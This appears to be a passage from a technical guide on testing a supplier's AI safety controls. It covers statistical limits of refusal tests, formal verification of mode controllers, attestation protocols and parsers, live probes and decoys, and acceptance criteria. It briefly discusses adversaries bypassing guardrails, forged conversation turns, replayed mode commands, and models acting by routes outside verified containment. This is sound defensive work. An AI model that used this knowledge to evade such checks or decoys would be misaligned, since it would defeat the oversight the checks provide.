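The same arithmetic undermines the supplier's main safety claim, that at most 0.2% of nerve agent requests succeed. The supplier's test allows four usable answers in 2,000 requests, or 0.2%, but that result would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.46% on the true success rate. To support the claim at that confidence level, the supplier would need either no usable answers in 2,000 requests or a larger test.

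These bounds hold only for faults like the ones the testers tried. Flipping the same bit in the same file 100 times is close to a single trial, because the hash comparison does the same thing every time. The testers will learn more by varying the file, the load on the server and the order of events.

The bounds also don't apply to an adversary, because an adversary chooses the fault. If a check misses 3% of random faults, an attacker who has studied it may need only one try to get past it.

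### Formal verification

*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a property holds in every case that a precise description of the system allows. It works best on small programs with clear rules, which include much of the software around the supplier's model, though different parts of that software need different tools.

#### Mode controllers

A *model checker* is a program that explores every state a simplified description of a system can reach. (The "model" here is the description, not a language model.) Engineers often write the description in a language called TLA+ and check it with TLC. If TLC reaches a state that breaks an invariant, it produces a *counterexample*, which lists the steps that led there.

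For the supplier, the description would include the session's mode and the status of an order. The invariant might be that the ordering tool never commits an order after receiving a restriction. TLC would quickly find the supplier's late-restriction problem. It would also find that a second check just before the commit point does not quite solve it:

1. The tool checks the mode for the second time and finds it normal.
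2. The tool receives a restriction.
3. The tool commits the order.

The tool has to check and commit in one indivisible step.

*AgentRFC* (2026) examines the protocols AI agents use to communicate. It checks 11 invariants separately, because the model checker TLC would otherwise stop at the first violation. It then replays each counterexample against working software to test whether the software has the fault or only the protocol's formal description does.

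The system descriptions used in these checks can be very small. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design for enforcing policies on AI agents, reports no violations in 324 states, with three possible actions and five policy versions. Many design mistakes show up in a description that small, but the result doesn't cover systems with more actions or policy versions.

The real code may also differ from the description. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) deals with this by proving a fail-closed rule twice. First, the logic solver Z3 found that no state in a model of the gate breaks the rule. Z3 also confirmed that a fail-open configuration was possible in the model, because otherwise the rule would be true but useless. Then Kani, a checker for Rust programs, verified the code that makes the decision. The gate calls that same code when it runs, so there is no separate copy of the decision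 logic to fall out of date.

#### Attestation protocols

A *protocol prover* looks for attacks on an exchange of messages. It usually assumes an attacker who controls the network and can read, drop, alter or replay any message, but cannot break the cryptography.

*Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) used the Tamarin prover to check the attestation protocol of Hacher, a system for running cloud customers' programs in TEEs. Tamarin proved that no sequence of messages could break either of two properties. The first was secrecy, which meant that private keys and encrypted data stayed hidden unless someone explicitly compromised them. The second was authenticity, which meant that an attested result came from running the right program on validated inputs.

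The proof doesn't model how the hardware creates its signed report, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has extracted the signing key from the chip, as in the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks. The supplier could run Tamarin on a description of its own protocol, then delete the nonce from the description and run Tamarin again. If the second run doesn't find a replay attack, the description is probably wrong.

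#### Parsers and verifiers

A *parser* turns raw bytes into data that a program can use. The parsers that read model manifests and attestation documents are good candidates for formal proofs of correctness, because they process files before anyone knows whether the files are genuine. A bug in one of these parsers could let a malicious file take over the program that checks it.

Proofs about real code used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude wrote proofs that the same programs wouldn't crash on any input up to a set size. The core of the Rocq proof checker verified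 every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, when it runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The libraries may still have other bugs. For example, a signature library could accept a forged signature without crashing.

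OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used parser. The proofs don't cover multithreading problems, libraries loaded at runtime, or faulty hardware. A supplier that uses an unpatched version of one of the verified libraries, or compiles it for a different processor, can't rely on the proof.

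Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering the whole run of an ordinary x86 Linux program.

Signal, the encrypted messaging system, is probably the closest example to what the supplier needs, because the proofs about its code cover security properties as well as crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved that the code authenticates messages and keeps past messages secret even if someone later steals the keys. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

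According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library, and they exclude key generation. The work took four weeks. The researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved that each one broke a security guarantee. Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) quotes a news report that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. That result is more convincing because the method detected the old bugs.

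#### What the proofs assume

A proof is only as useful as its specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude describe one of the company's programs in formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. They call this excellent bug-finding but say it doesn't show that the program is correct. They think the hard part now is choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this view, but the Signal figures support it, since someone still has to read those 26,000 lines.

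A specification can itself be tested against real systems. OpenNET reports that in the Anthropic project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

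Nobody can yet write "refuses dangerous requests" as a mathematical property of a model's weights, so none of these proofs covers a refusal. *Containment Verification* (2026) avoids the problem by proving that the software between the model and the outside world enforces its limits on every action the model could send it, however capable or badly behaved the model is. This is about as strong a guarantee as the supplier's ordering tool could have, but it covers only actions that go through the verified software, so the supplier still has to look for other routes the model could use to act.

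Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. A reviewer who hears the phrase should ask which property was proved, for which exact program and under which assumptions.

### Testing after launch

Invariants stop holding because people keep changing the system. Staff renew a certificate, add a tool or set a flag to get through an outage, and an existing check stops working.

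OpenAI plans to use its own models to regularly test "critical security invariants" in its research systems. It is also adding automated probes that check whether controls still work, and decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. When it published the plan, its existing security teams were doing the first assessments, and it was still working towards continuous testing by AI agents.

Some tests have to run in the real system, since an isolated copy may not have the same faults. The flag that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers affected traffic from particular platforms. Sending a harmless sentence designed to trigger the classifiers through each platform every day would probably have exposed the gap within a day, instead of after nearly a year.

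A reasonable schedule for the supplier might be:

- **Every minute, in the real system:** place a harmless order in a restricted test session, and send the guardrail its forbidden sentence.
- **Every day, in the real system:** plant a forged turn in a test conversation, and replay an old mode command to a test session.
- **Every week, in the copy:** run all eight single faults.
- **Every three months, in the copy:** run the pairs, the recovery tests and a new search for bypasses.

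The tests can also stop working. If a planted forgery is supposed to raise an alarm every day, staff should treat a day without that alarm as a fault.

### Acceptance criteria

A reviewer could accept the supplier's system if all of these are true:

1. Every row of the dependency table has a test, or a written reason for not having one.
2. Each of the eight faults caused no safety failure in at least 100 varied trials. The supplier fixed the number of trials in advance and started again from zero after every repair.
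3. Ordinary orders and questions worked before and after each fault.
4. The evidence for each result came from something other than the component under test.
5. No single fault, and no single person's account, defeated every layer protecting against the same harm.
6. A tester who knew the design, and had at least ten working days, found no way round the gate. The report lists the routes they tried.
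7. No restriction disappeared during recovery without a safety officer's approval.
8. For every program the supplier calls formally verified, the hash of the running program matches the one in the proof.

The numbers in this list are judgements, and a supplier of more dangerous products should choose stricter ones. A check that passes a hundred trials without a miss could still have a miss rate of 3%, which is acceptable only if another independent layer can catch what it misses.

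Some changes should trigger a retest immediately:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model, compressed copy, chat template or system prompt | The refusal tests and every fault that involves loading a model |
| New tool, network route or shared service | The search for bypasses |
| New key, certificate or staff permission | The expired-signer and replay tests, and any pair of faults one person could now cause |
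| Edit to the policy store | The refusal, mode-change and context tests |
| Update to a verified program or its compiler, or a move to a different processor | The proof |
| Security incident or near miss | Every test on the affected chain, and a new search for bypasses before service resumes |

If none of these happens for three months, the supplier should still rerun the whole plan, because somebody may have changed something without telling the testers.
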